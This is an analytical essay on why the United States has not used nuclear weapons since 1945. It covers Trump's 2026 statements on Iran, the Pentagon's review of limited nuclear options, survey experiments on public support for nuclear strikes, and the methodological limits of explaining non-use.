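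A preliminary deal in June broke down within weeks, and the United States resumed a naval blockade of Iran's ports. At the end of August, American forces hit two rocket launchers on an island in the strait, and Iran fired at least eight ballistic missiles at American troops in Jordan. On 31 August a reporter asked Trump if he had ruled out using a nuclear weapon. According to Mediafax's *Trump exclude un atac nuclear asupra Iranului*, which cites Fox News, he said that he had, because there was no reason to use one, though he would not normally say so. He then lost his temper, calling the question stupid and saying that Iran was already "totally defeated militarily", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*.

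In mid-October Trump told the television channel Newsmax, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to." He added that no country was a greater nuclear power than the United States, according to Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026). On 3 November he told Politico, "I don't need it."

### Pickaxe Mountain

His November answer came after Tucker Carlson, a conservative commentator and former ally, claimed that the administration might be days away from a nuclear strike on Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site about a mile from Natanz. Carlson gave no evidence, and the White House said he had no insight into its planning. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican member of Congress, had earlier claimed that officials were discussing nuclear weapons in strategy meetings. Nobody has confirmed her claim either.

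By some estimates, the main halls at Iran's Pickaxe Mountain lie 100 metres down under granite, probably out of reach of the largest conventional bunker-busting bomb (Cook 2026, *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like*). William Alberque, a former NATO official, described a possible attack in which several conventional bunker-busters would dig a hole in the mountainside and a B61 nuclear bomb would follow them in. Exploding the bomb inside the hole would do more damage below ground and, he hoped, spread less fallout.

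But even a nuclear strike would have been of doubtful military use. No plans of the site are publicly available, and outside analysts do not know how many levels it has. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, judged from satellite photographs in September that the site did not yet seem able to enrich uranium. Destroying it probably would not have eliminated Iran's existing stockpile either. The political scientist Reid Pauly told Cook that a nuclear strike on Iran would be "catastrophically stupid" because it would encourage other countries to get nuclear weapons.

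Trump played down the problem, saying that week that attacking Pickaxe Mountain was "not a big deal" and might take an hour. His planners may have been less sure. World Israel News' *Trump warns Iran would use nukes within 24 hours* (2026) mentions reported plans to use the huge blast bomb that the air force dropped in Afghanistan in 2017, and planners' doubts about whether it suited some of the targets.

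There were limited conventional strikes in November but no large attack. Trump's party lost heavily in the midterm elections, amid public anger about the war and fuel prices. On 1 December he said of Iran, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer", and promised to keep up the blockade for as long as necessary. Three days later Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. After nine months of war, the United States had not reopened the strait or accounted for the uranium, but it had not used a nuclear weapon.

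### Need and prohibition

On all four occasions, Trump talked about whether nuclear weapons were needed. This is an argument from military utility, and it would no longer hold if conventional weapons failed to do something he badly wanted done. His claim that Iran was totally defeated was an exaggeration, since Iran could still fire missiles at American troops and close the strait. But nuclear weapons would not have been much use against sea mines and mobile launchers. The argument is weakest for Pickaxe Mountain, where he denied that conventional means were inadequate. He could also wait, because the site was unfinished and the blockade gave him something else to try.

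His other reason, that nobody should ever be allowed to use a nuclear weapon, does not depend on Iran's defeat. In Tannenwald's terms, this is the stronger kind of taboo talk, because it allows no exceptions and does not mention consequences. He also volunteered it, since the reporter had asked only what he would do and he had already answered.

Still, it was one sentence, and he did not repeat it in the later answers. He may have been thinking mainly of other countries, since he had spent months insisting that Iran must never have a bomb, and that same day he spoke of Iran trying to "blow up one of our cities". "Allowed" is a natural word for someone thinking about what to permit other countries. AFP (2026) pointed out that the statement, taken literally, contradicted American doctrine, which allows first use.

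If he did hold a moral rule, it applied to nuclear weapons, not to killing civilians, since he had threatened a whole civilization sixteen days earlier. Truman made a similar distinction when he recoiled from the atomic bomb while his air force burned North Korea's cities.

Trump did not mention retaliation, allies or voters, though any of them might have influenced him. Iran could not answer in kind, and Russia had said in 2025 only that an American nuclear strike would be a "catastrophic development". Fear of a nuclear reply is therefore a weaker explanation here than it was in Korea or Vietnam. (How the public would have reacted to a nuclear strike is a separate question.)

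### What a president's public words can prove

Earlier presidents' public statements have been a poor guide to whether they would use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower told reporters in 1955 that he would use atomic weapons like bullets, but in private he treated them as a last resort. George H. W. Bush privately rejected nuclear use in 1990 but let Iraq believe he might use nuclear weapons. Historians learned this from minutes and memoirs, and they have neither for 2026. They do not know what options Trump's commanders prepared, whether he asked about them, or who objected. Even good evidence that officials had discussed a nuclear strike would not establish what Trump intended, as the planning for Khe Sanh in 1968 showed.

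His refusals are somewhat more informative than an ordinary reassurance because he gave up the ambiguity that James Baker had valued so highly in 1991, and in August he indicated that he knew he was doing so. A president who wanted to frighten Iran had more to gain by saying nothing. But he gave up little, since he alone could order a strike, no law held him to his word, and he had already shown in April how quickly he could change course. Iran did not rely on his word. In late October its official news agency carried advice on how to shelter from radioactive contamination, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Iran is preparing to deal with nuclear fallout*.

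The president's irritation at the question may be better evidence of a taboo than the reasons he gave. Eisenhower had presented nuclear use to reporters as ordinary, but in 2026 a president who had just threatened to destroy a civilization treated it as too foolish to ask about. However, he said it was foolish because Iran was beaten, so his answer does not show what he would have said in a war he thought he was losing.

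### A review of nuclear strategy

While Trump was ruling out nuclear weapons against Iran, the Pentagon was looking for more ways to use them against Russia and China. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told senators in March that he did not plan a formal Nuclear Posture Review. His office and Strategic Command, which runs the long-range nuclear forces, began a narrower study instead. At first the study seemed to be about whether the country had enough warheads to deter two large nuclear powers at once. When Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, described it at a conference in Omaha on 5 August, the emphasis had moved to limited nuclear options, meaning the use of a few weapons, probably of low yield, in a regional war.

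Colby argued that if Russia or China used a small nuclear weapon in such a war, and the president could respond only with a large strategic strike, the result might be a catastrophe "way out of proportion" to the dispute. More plausibly, Colby thought, the president would refuse to order the strike, and an opponent who expected that refusal might risk using a nuclear weapon in the first place. Smaller options would make the American threat to respond believable and so, in theory, deter the attack. Correll said the policy aimed to "raise the threshold" at which an adversary would consider nuclear use and called it "deterrence first and foremost", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Critics of massive retaliation reasoned in much the same way in the 1950s.

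The United States already had some weapons of this kind, including the low-yield warhead on its submarine missiles and a guided B61 bomb. Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) adds that the navy plans to have a nuclear cruise missile at sea by 2032, and that a Senate committee wants two more tactical weapons, one air-launched and one ground-launched. Colby needs to explain why the existing weapons are not enough, and he does not intend to publish the review.

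He and Correll said that declared policy, which leaves room for first use, would not change. They did not make clear whether the new options were for responding to a nuclear attack or for using nuclear weapons first, perhaps to avoid losing a conventional war. This is the central worry of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for nuclear restraint. In *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), it asks whether regional defence will come to depend on threats to start a nuclear war.

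The same article describes a possible benefit. NBC News had reported that the review would play down damage limitation, the requirement that American forces be able to destroy or intercept an enemy's nuclear weapons before they do much harm. That requirement has driven arms races, because each side builds more as the other does. Colby came close to accepting that neither the United States nor China could dominate the other. Some Republicans in Congress disliked the review for that reason. They think the threat of a small nuclear strike works only if the opponent knows it would lose a larger exchange.

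Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley wrote to Hegseth on 24 November, calling tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction" and asking him to drop the plans. According to Common Dreams, they argued that the only clear firebreak against a nuclear catastrophe is the line between nuclear weapons and all others, and that weapons that leaders consider more usable blur that line. This argument applies Schelling's convention to decisions about which weapons to buy. The senators requested a classified briefing and asked for written answers by 15 December.

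Colby and the senators both think that smaller weapons make nuclear use more plausible. Colby expects this to restrain Russia and China, while the senators expect it to tempt American presidents. It could do both, and nobody can measure which effect would be larger, because no two nuclear states have ever fought a limited nuclear war. The war with Iran is slight evidence against the senators' view, since Trump had low-yield weapons throughout and said he would not use them. But those weapons would have been poorly suited to the deep bunkers that mattered most, and Iran was never close to defeating American forces. In a war over Taiwan, an American president might be losing to a nuclear-armed opponent and would have many more suitable targets, such as ships at sea.

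## What the American public would permit

In an August 1945 poll, 85 per cent of Americans approved of Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 2015, only 46 per cent thought it had been "the right thing to do", according to *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (Parker, 2017). If Americans came to abhor nuclear weapons, presidents may have held back because they expected voters to punish them for using them. But people's views of a war that ended long ago may not show what they would accept during a war.

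### Polls during the wars

Most Americans supported using atomic weapons in Korea in late 1951, and most opposed using them in Vietnam in early 1968. Presidents did not use them in either war, so public opposition cannot have been necessary for restraint.

Public opinion may still have helped prevent nuclear use in Vietnam. But Johnson never asked his senior advisers whether the public would support a nuclear strike, and the protesters of 1969 marched against the war as a whole. The Korean poll also counts against the State Department's 1948 prediction that voters might force a reluctant president to use the bomb.

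Presidents have to judge what voters want, and they may be wrong. Eisenhower's government campaigned to make tactical nuclear weapons seem ordinary, although a majority of Americans had recently been willing to use atomic weapons in Korea. Nixon expected a nuclear strike to cause an uproar at home, while Cheney thought the public would have tolerated one in 1991. Fear of a public backlash could restrain a president even if it were mistaken, but then the president's beliefs, rather than the public's, would explain non-use.

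### Hiroshima in Iran

A general question about using atomic weapons in a war leaves out what the bomb would achieve and how many people it would kill. Political scientists have supplied these details in survey experiments. They give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a fictional news story, so they can attribute differences in the answers to whatever they changed.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino presented Americans with a hypothetical al-Qaeda laboratory that was building an atomic bomb, and varied how likely nuclear and conventional strikes were to destroy it. Support for the nuclear strike rose sharply when it was more likely to succeed than the conventional one. People who still opposed it seemed to fear mainly that it would set a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.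 Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them largely by their military utility.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) posed a much harsher choice. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a story modelled on the situation of 1945. Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, in which case 20,000 Americans might die, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war. According to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*, the fictional attack killed 2,403 sailors, a detail modelled on Pearl Harbor, and 59 per cent of respondents backed a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When the strike would kill 2 million, 60 per cent approved. Sagan said in a talk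 reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017) that approval stayed strong even when there was a diplomatic alternative.

An even larger share approved of killing 100,000 Iranian civilians with conventional bombs. Some Americans therefore objected to the nuclear weapon itself, but most approved of each attack despite the older rule against killing civilians. A large majority of those who favoured the nuclear strike said the Iranian people were partly to blame for it because they had not overthrown their government.

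These findings are hard to reconcile with a taboo among the public. They are weaker evidence about why presidents held back, because Sagan and Valentino measured what Americans would accept if the bomb were likely to save thousands of soldiers, and no general after 1945 could confidently offer a president that prospect. Truman's planners could not promise to find Chinese troops in time to bomb them, and the JASON scientists doubted that thousands of nuclear weapons would defeat the Viet Cong.

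### Changing the options

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery objected that a president would always have options besides a nuclear strike and a costly ground war. In 2021 Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist, repeated the Iran experiment with about 900 Americans and also asked whether they would rather withdraw. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) reports that a small majority approved of the strike but only a third preferred it to withdrawing.

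The number of American lives at stake also matters. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 2,957 Americans read a similar story, except that the United States was expected to win the ground war anyway. The number of American soldiers who would die before it won varied between groups, and one group was told only that the war was causing political tension and public opposition.

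| Survey | What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino, 2015 | Approve a strike killing 100,000, to save 20,000 troops | 59% |
| Schwartz, 2021 | Approve a strike killing 100,000 | 53.7% |
| Schwartz, 2021 | Prefer that strike to continuing the ground war | 40.1% |
| Schwartz, 2021 | Prefer that strike to withdrawing | About a third |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, 2024 | Prefer a strike killing 100,000, to save 40,000 troops | 50% |
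| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, 2024 | Prefer a strike killing 100,000, with no troop losses mentioned | 13.8% |

Support may have declined since 2015. Schwartz suggests that the norm has strengthened somewhat, because Sagan and Valentino found no real gap between approving of the strike and preferring it. But the surveys recruited people differently, and the 2024 sample contained roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans by design, so the figures do not establish a trend.

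Schwartz found that more than one respondent in ten would have approved of a nuclear strike that they would not have chosen. He thinks approval is the better guide for policy, since leaders probably care less about what voters would have preferred beforehand. That may be true of a president who has already decided to strike. But public opinion does not force a president who is still deciding to choose either way, because about half the public would accept a strike and most would be content without one.

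Americans look more restrained when they can choose between many kinds of weapon. In January 2023, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (*Too brutal for war*, 2026) surveyed 1,046 American adults about a hypothetical war in which China and Russia were fighting Japan. Each person compared ten pairs of possible American strikes on a munitions factory. The strikes varied randomly in the type of weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and whether they would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters when the others stay the same.

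Expected deaths mattered most to respondents. But even when deaths and the chance of success were equal, they liked nuclear weapons least, slightly less than biological and chemical weapons and far less than conventional ones. When they had to choose between a nuclear strike that was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear strike with poorer odds, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76 per cent of the time. In *Atomic Aversion*, people had preferred the more effective nuclear strike.

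Allison and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the longer list of weapons. The opponent probably matters too. China and Russia, unlike al-Qaeda, could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so some of the restraint may be fear. But fear of retaliation does not easily explain why respondents ranked nuclear weapons only slightly below chemical and biological ones. They seem to put all three in a separate class from conventional weapons, as American officials learned to do after 1945.

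### Risk, punishment and the "better" bomb

In the 2024 survey, more than 20 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 American soldiers. Support for killing 100,000 Iranians rose with the number of soldiers at risk. Support for killing 2 million rose more slowly, to 35.9 per cent when 40,000 American lives were at stake. Some respondents weighed the two death tolls against each other. One thought that killing 100,000 foreigners to save 40,000 Americans was acceptable but that killing 2 million was not.

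The researchers attribute this partly to psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. Respondents who see only one toll may react to 100,000 deaths much as they would to 2 million. Seeing both tolls together makes the difference obvious, which can make the smaller strike attractive. "It's kind of like a bargain," one respondent wrote. Among people first shown only the strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6 per cent preferred it to the ground war. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent.

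A president reading a list of military options could make the same mistake. If an adviser includes a very large strike, a smaller one may look moderate, whether or not the adviser intends it. The experiment cannot show that presidents would react this way, but it gives some support to critics who worry about limited nuclear options.

Support for nuclear use was also closely related to attitudes to punishment. The researchers asked eight questions, including whether respondents favoured the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer. People who gave at least five punitive answers were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those who gave one or none. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to support the strike that would kill 100,000 (43.5 per cent compared with 20.6 per cent), but this difference almost disappeared among the most punitive members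 of each party.

The researchers conclude that punitiveness accounts for most of the gap between the parties. But several questions in their punitiveness index were about abortion, guns and the southern border, on which the parties already disagree. The index therefore partly measures party loyalty, so using it to explain party differences is somewhat circular. The association with the death penalty is more convincing because Sagan and Valentino had also found it.

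Women were more willing than men to support the strikes whenever the story included the number of American soldiers who would die, and less willing when it didn't. The researchers think women cared more about protecting the troops.

### Which arguments change minds

Charli Carpenter, whose laboratory at the University of Massachusetts surveys opinion on the laws of war, reports that since 2017 a steady 83 per cent of Americans have considered the use of nuclear weapons a violation of international law. In her experiments, support for nuclear strikes fell when she told people about the law or reminded them of the weapons' inhumane effects. But since roughly half of Schwartz's respondents approved of a strike, many Americans would probably approve of a nuclear attack that they believed was illegal.

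In a real crisis, supporters of a strike would also make their case, so Sagan and Valentino tested arguments for and against nuclear use together in a 2025 study. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, reports that most messages had limited effects, which counter-arguments largely cancelled. Legal and moral arguments did little. The exception was a warning that American use would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which still reduced support after people had read the opposing arguments.

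This fits what Press, Sagan and Valentino found in 2013. Americans who oppose nuclear use seem to hold a view closer to Schelling's convention than to Tannenwald's taboo, since they value the line between nuclear and other weapons for the protection it gives them. Johnson made the same kind of argument in his 1964 campaign. Carpenter's results are compatible with this, because information about the law may change minds when nobody argues against it and lose its effect once somebody does.

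### Would allies object?

American officials often expected a nuclear strike to cost them their allies. Schwartz doubts that foreign publics would be so harsh. He told about 800 Americans that a nuclear strike had destroyed an Islamic State atomic weapons laboratory and killed 1,000 civilians, and varied which country had carried it out. About 54 per cent approved when the attacker was the United States or France, and about 40 per cent when it was Russia or Pakistan. In a survey of more than 650 Indians, he found no sign that they approved less of an American strike than of an Indian one, though they approved less of a Pakistani one.

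He had predicted before the surveys that people would judge an ally more severely than their own government, so he did not simply find what he expected. In another experiment, Americans approved less of a Russian strike even when it used conventional weapons, which suggests they were reacting to Russia rather than to nuclear weapons.

But an attack on a terrorist laboratory is a poor test of the alliance problem that Truman and Eisenhower faced. Attlee and Churchill feared a wider war in which Soviet bombs might fall on Britain, and Asian governments saw the prospect of another atomic attack on Asians as a racial insult. Schwartz's respondents had nothing comparable to fear or resent. His results suggest that foreigners do not automatically condemn a nuclear strike, but the results cannot show that the allies of the 1950s would have accepted one.

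### Do leaders listen?

Politicians respond to voters on questions of war. Schwartz cites an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that citizens supported it, because they feared the political consequences of defying the public. He also cites Joshua Kertzer, who compared 162 experimental effects on elites and on the public and found that more than 98 per cent ran in the same direction. Leaders and voters therefore usually react alike to new information, though they may start from different positions. *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, found that the two groups differed substantially in their support for such strikes.

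In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) tested the question directly on members of the British parliament and on American and British government employees who worked on policy. Participants imagined advising the president or prime minister during three fictional crises: possible nuclear first use after an Iranian chemical attack, possible retaliation for a North Korean nuclear strike, and a nuclear conflict between India and Pakistan that they watched from outside. The researchers varied what participants learned about public support.

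*Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) found that public support significantly increased elites' willingness to endorse first use against a non-nuclear opponent. It also affected whether they believed a leader would order a strike. The effect was weaker when the enemy had already used a nuclear weapon. Smetana and colleagues conclude that public opinion can encourage nuclear use as well as restrain it.

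This is the best evidence that opinion could matter in a future crisis, though the participants only imagined being advisers and would not have had to give the order even in that role. It fits poorly with the Korean War, when majority support for using nuclear weapons did not persuade Truman to use them.

Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines declassified American war games played by officials and other members of the strategic elite. Players turned down nuclear weapons partly because using them would damage their country's reputation, and in one game they cited "world revulsion". They had no voters to answer to, so their reluctance must have come from somewhere else, perhaps their own beliefs or professional training, though no real soldiers were dying while they deliberated.

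In *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) argues that ordinary citizens seldom think about nuclear weapons and know little about them, which helps explain why their views differ from those of national security elites. People with weakly held opinions are easier to persuade. Schwartz reports that Abigail Post and Todd Sechser found that public support for nuclear use falls when leaders speak against it. The restraint that pollsters measure may therefore partly reflect what presidents and officials have said, in which case it cannot also explain why those leaders held back.

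In Carpenter's surveys, only 31 per cent of Americans who had served in the armed forces thought the president should be able to launch a nuclear weapon whenever he judged it necessary. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the share who would allow nuclear use only in "extreme and limited circumstances" rose from 48 to 61 per cent. But neither they nor other voters can impose that limit during a crisis, because a president can order a strike before the public hears of it. Voters can only reward or punish the president afterwards, and about half of them say they would approve if the strike saved enough American soldiers. For most of the period since 1945, the public has accepted restraint but not required it, and it would probably have accepted a nuclear strike too if a president had argued that one was necessary.

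## What the cases share and how far non-use can be explained

American voters would probably have accepted a nuclear strike on some occasions, so most of the restraint must have come from presidents, their advisers and the circumstances they faced. The table compares the main cases in which American leaders could have used the bomb. It leaves out Cuba in 1962 because fear of Soviet retaliation alone would have held back almost any president.

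| Case | Did leaders consider use? | Expected military value | Risk of retaliation | Allied objection | American public | Moral language in the record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1945 | Yes, as the plan from the start | High | None in kind | None of weight | Unaware; 85% approved afterwards | A few officials and scientists | Two cities destroyed |
| Monopoly, 1945–49 | In war plans; some urged preventive war | Great damage, no quick victory | Red Army could take Western Europe | Little; Europeans relied on the bomb | Officials expected support in a war | Truman, in private | Non-use |
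| Korea, 1950–51 | Yes, with conditional authority in 1951 | Low in Korea, higher in Manchuria | Soviet attack on Japan or Europe | Strong | Majority in favour in late 1951 | Truman, in public and private | Non-use; the army recovered |
| Korea, 1953 | Yes, in an approved contingency plan | High if the war spread to China | Soviet air raids on Japan | Strong | No clear evidence for 1953 | Complaints about the "tabu" | Non-use; armistice came first |
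| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | A Pentagon group studied it | Might save the garrison, not the war | Indirect, against Britain | Britain refused to join in | Congress wary of another land war | Little that is reliable | Non-use; the garrison fell |
| Taiwan Strait, 1954–58 | Yes, as a last resort | High if conventional defence failed | Serious by 1958 | Strong, above all in Japan | Divided by 1958 | Mostly about other people's revulsion | Non-use; Quemoy and Matsu held |
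| Vietnam under Johnson | Briefly, around Khe Sanh | Some fixed targets, little against guerrillas | Disputed | Japan, by official forecasts | 55% opposed in 1968 | Strongest in later recollections | Non-use; Khe Sanh held |
| Vietnam under Nixon | Yes, as a small part of Duck Hook | Doubtful | Low, but relations with Moscow and Beijing at stake | Japan, by official forecasts | Mass protests against the war | Little from Nixon | Non-use; conventional escalation |
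| Iraq, 1991 | Cheney asked for figures | Low: 17 weapons per division | Chemical or biological | France, in public | Cheney expected tolerance | Several officials | Non-use; quick victory |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Unknown | Doubtful against deep sites | None in kind | Wide criticism of Trump's April threat | Split in earlier surveys | One sentence from Trump | Non-use; war unresolved |

### What recurs and what differs

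No restraint appears in every case. Fear of nuclear retaliation was absent in 1991 and 2026, allies hardly objected during the US nuclear monopoly, the public favoured atomic weapons in 1951, and Eisenhower left almost no record of moral objections of his own. Doubt about what the bomb would achieve comes closest to appearing in every case, although it did not stop officers from writing nuclear plans.

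The moral language changed more across the cases than anything else in the table. Truman spoke of dead children, while the diplomats and presidents of the 1950s mostly reported what other people felt. In 1968 and 1991, officials dismissed the subject as if everyone already agreed.

American officials repeatedly named an event that would make them use nuclear weapons, or at least reconsider, and each time the event did not happen. In December 1950 it was the destruction of the army retreating through Korea, in 1951 a major air attack from outside Korea, in 1953 the collapse of the armistice talks, in 1958 the failure of conventional weapons at Quemoy, in 1968 the loss of Khe Sanh, and for Cheney in 1991 an Iraqi gas attack. So the record of non-use includes some refusals and many cases in which presidents never had to decide. Tannenwald accepts this for 1953, which she calls to some extent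 a "nondecision". In her view, the taboo prevented a casual resort to the bomb, which left time for other developments, in this case China's decision to settle.

### Explaining something that did not happen

The historian Francis Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, calls explaining why something did not happen a "methodological nightmare". Historians disagree even about events that did happen. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, points out that scholars have read millions of pages on the origins of the First World War without settling what caused it. He is writing mainly about thermonuclear war between great powers. A single American decision about Korea or Vietnam is easier to study because minutes record the arguments, but several difficulties remain.

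In 1950 Truman had few bombs to spare and few good targets. His allies were nervous, war with the Soviet Union was possible, and he was himself horrified by the weapon. Two or three of these reasons would probably have been enough to prevent its use. When several causes are each sufficient, removing any one of them would not change the outcome, so it is easy to conclude mistakenly that none of them mattered. Tannenwald adds that non-use coincided with other features of the Cold War, including the absence of conventional war between the major powers and the division of Europe into spheres that both sides accepted. One rival explanation in her book is that major war of every kind was dying out. That might account for peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it does not explain restraint in Korea or Vietnam, where the United States fought for years.

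There are also very few cases, and they are not independent. Dean Rusk advised on Korea and then on Vietnam. Eisenhower told Johnson what he would do about China. Each president inherited a longer record of non-use than the last, so ten cases provide much less information than ten separate experiments would.

The written record may also leave out people's reasons. The JASON physicists made a military case because they thought the Pentagon would ignore a moral one. Public doctrine can mislead even more. Gavin found that in the 1960s Robert McNamara championed "flexible response", a strategy that required more conventional troops in Europe, while pressing to bring American troops home to save foreign currency. Part of the strategy's purpose was to keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb. Gavin came across this while researching monetary policy, and someone who read only the nuclear files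 could easily have missed it.

Participants' later accounts are weak evidence of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons. Nixon said in 1985 that he had considered using them four times, but Kissinger denied it. McNamara, the former secretary of defense, gave his moral reasons in 1997, when they could only help his reputation. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's military assistant, is more persuasive because he disliked the influence of moral objections. He wrote in 1992 that the moral argument against nuclear weapons "took on the force of religious belief", and he worried that this weakened deterrence. But he too was writing more than twenty years after Duck Hook.

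The strongest taboo might leave no trace in the record, because officials would never discuss breaking it. In March 1968 a group of elder statesmen met Johnson's officials to review the military options in Vietnam. According to the notes, using atomic weapons was "unthinkable", and the group apparently did not discuss it. A Pentagon official told Tannenwald that in 1991 nuclear weapons "were not part of our mindset". Officials would talk this way whether they had fully absorbed a prohibition or simply had no use for the weapon.

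Some of the evidence is also missing or became public late. Dulles's statement in March 1953 that the United States could not use an atomic bomb "in the present state of world opinion" is one of the clearest admissions in the record, but Tannenwald notes that the government kept one clause of it secret until December 1996. Powell had his 1991 analysis destroyed. For the war with Iran, historians have almost nothing except officials' public statements.

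### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a case of non-use should change anyone's mind. Suppose there are two possible explanations of a president's restraint. Under "taboo", moral belief about the weapon (his own or other people's) holds him back. Under "utility", he asks only whether the bomb would work better than the alternatives. Someone who starts with even odds between them and then learns that the president did not use the bomb should believe in the taboo with probability

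P(taboo | non-use) = P(non-use | taboo) / [P(non-use | taboo) + P(non-use | utility)]

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of case | Chance of non-use under taboo | Chance of non-use under utility | Belief in taboo afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb has little value | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| Bomb has high value, little risk of retaliation | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Even chance of either | 94.5% | 62.5% | 60% |

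If the bomb would achieve little, almost any president would choose not to use it, so non-use is very weak evidence about his reasons. Ten such cases, even if they were independent, would raise belief in the taboo only to 60 per cent. It would take 27 of them to provide as much evidence as one case of non-use when the bomb was valuable and safe to use. Cases with a high risk of retaliation are equally weak evidence, because a president with no moral objection would also hold back.

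In the last row, a historian cannot tell whether the president thought the bomb would work. Most of the real cases are like this.

The same reasoning applies to documents. A public speech about the horror of nuclear weapons is weak evidence of a taboo, because a president acting only on calculation might give the same speech. A private complaint about the restraint from someone who wants to use the weapons is much stronger evidence. In August 1953 Admiral Radford, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, protested to the National Security Council that the country was spending vast sums on nuclear weapons while holding back from using them out of concern for public opinion. His protest, like the complaints of Eisenhower and Dulles, is good evidence that the restraint existed, but not that it decided any particular case.

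### Whether any case truly qualifies

The strongest evidence for a taboo would be a case in which the United States deliberately refused to use nuclear weapons despite their high expected value and little risk of retaliation. The expected value was higher in the war plan of May 1953 than in most cases. General Collins explained that American forces would use mustard gas to drive the Chinese out of their dug-in positions and then hit them in the open with atomic weapons. The Joint Chiefs thought atomic attacks outside Korea would be "highly advantageous". But they feared retaliation against Japan, and the armistice ended the fighting without Eisenhower having refused to use atomic weapons.

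If Rusk remembered correctly, Truman refused to use a nuclear weapon on the Yalu dam after a conventional bomb had barely marked it. The danger of a wider war could explain this refusal too. That danger may have mattered less later, since American aircraft attacked hydroelectric plants on the Yalu with conventional bombs in June 1952.

The United States had no urgent need to destroy Libya's suspected chemical plant at Tarhuna, although a Pentagon official said in 1996 that only a nuclear weapon could do it, and Libya had no means of nuclear retaliation. The plant was unfinished, the two countries were not at war, and the bomb the official had in mind was not yet in service. Similarly, three nuclear bombs at Dien Bien Phu might have saved the garrison without saving the French war effort.

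That leaves Iraq in 1991, where the risk of nuclear retaliation was lowest and a president did decide against using nuclear weapons. But judging by Powell's figures, they would have been an awkward way to fight the Republican Guard, and the coalition expected to win without them, so none of the post-1945 cases fully qualifies.

Some smaller episodes are more useful than whole wars because they hold the military effect nearly constant. Samuel Cohen described an imaginary cannon that would use a nuclear explosion to fire only conventional explosives onto the battlefield, and his audience still rejected it because of the nuclear explosion. Nixon accepted the political consequences of mining Haiphong in 1972 but ruled out nuclear weapons in the same campaign. Powell rejected using nuclear weapons before he had seen any numbers. These episodes suggest that people treated the nuclear line as important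 in itself. They cannot show whether people did so from moral conviction or, as Schelling argued, to keep a clear limit on war.

### More than two explanations

Goddard and Larkin argue that scholars have made non-use harder to explain by sorting explanations into rationalist ones, which concern consequences, and normative ones, which concern what people think is right. Each category contains mechanisms that can work against each other.

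Nuclear retaliation would be so destructive that even a small chance of it can be enough to deter an opponent. Deterrence can also depend on credibility, meaning that an opponent holds back only if it believes the other side would really retaliate. Eisenhower's threat of massive retaliation promised enormous destruction but was not very credible. Accurate low-yield weapons make a threat more credible but less destructive. If fear of destruction has prevented nuclear war, these weapons are dangerous because they make a nuclear exchange look bearable. They help if credibility has prevented it, as Colby's 2026 case for limited nuclear options assumes.

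Goddard and Larkin distinguish the nuclear taboo from the norm of noncombatant immunity, which forbids killing civilians deliberately or disproportionately. They credit recent survey research with making the same distinction. In one experiment by Smetana and Onderco, for example, Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, where no civilians would have died. Greater accuracy weakens only the objection about civilians. Asked about this in 2017, General James Cartwright, who had commanded American nuclear forces, said that making the weapons more precise could make them more usable.

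The survey research, they say, leaves out how people argue over norms. People live under several norms at once, such as a duty to defend their country and a prohibition on nuclear weapons, and they choose among them, reinterpret them and use them against opponents. When American Catholic bishops condemned deterrence in the 1980s for relying on mass slaughter, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter turned their objection into a moral case for more precise nuclear weapons. Campaigners for a nuclear ban may now face the same reply, because stressing that nuclear weapons are indiscriminate helps anyone who can claim that a new one is not. The norm against assassination weakened in a similar way once drones could strike individuals and defenders of "targeted killing" presented it as self-defence that spared civilians.

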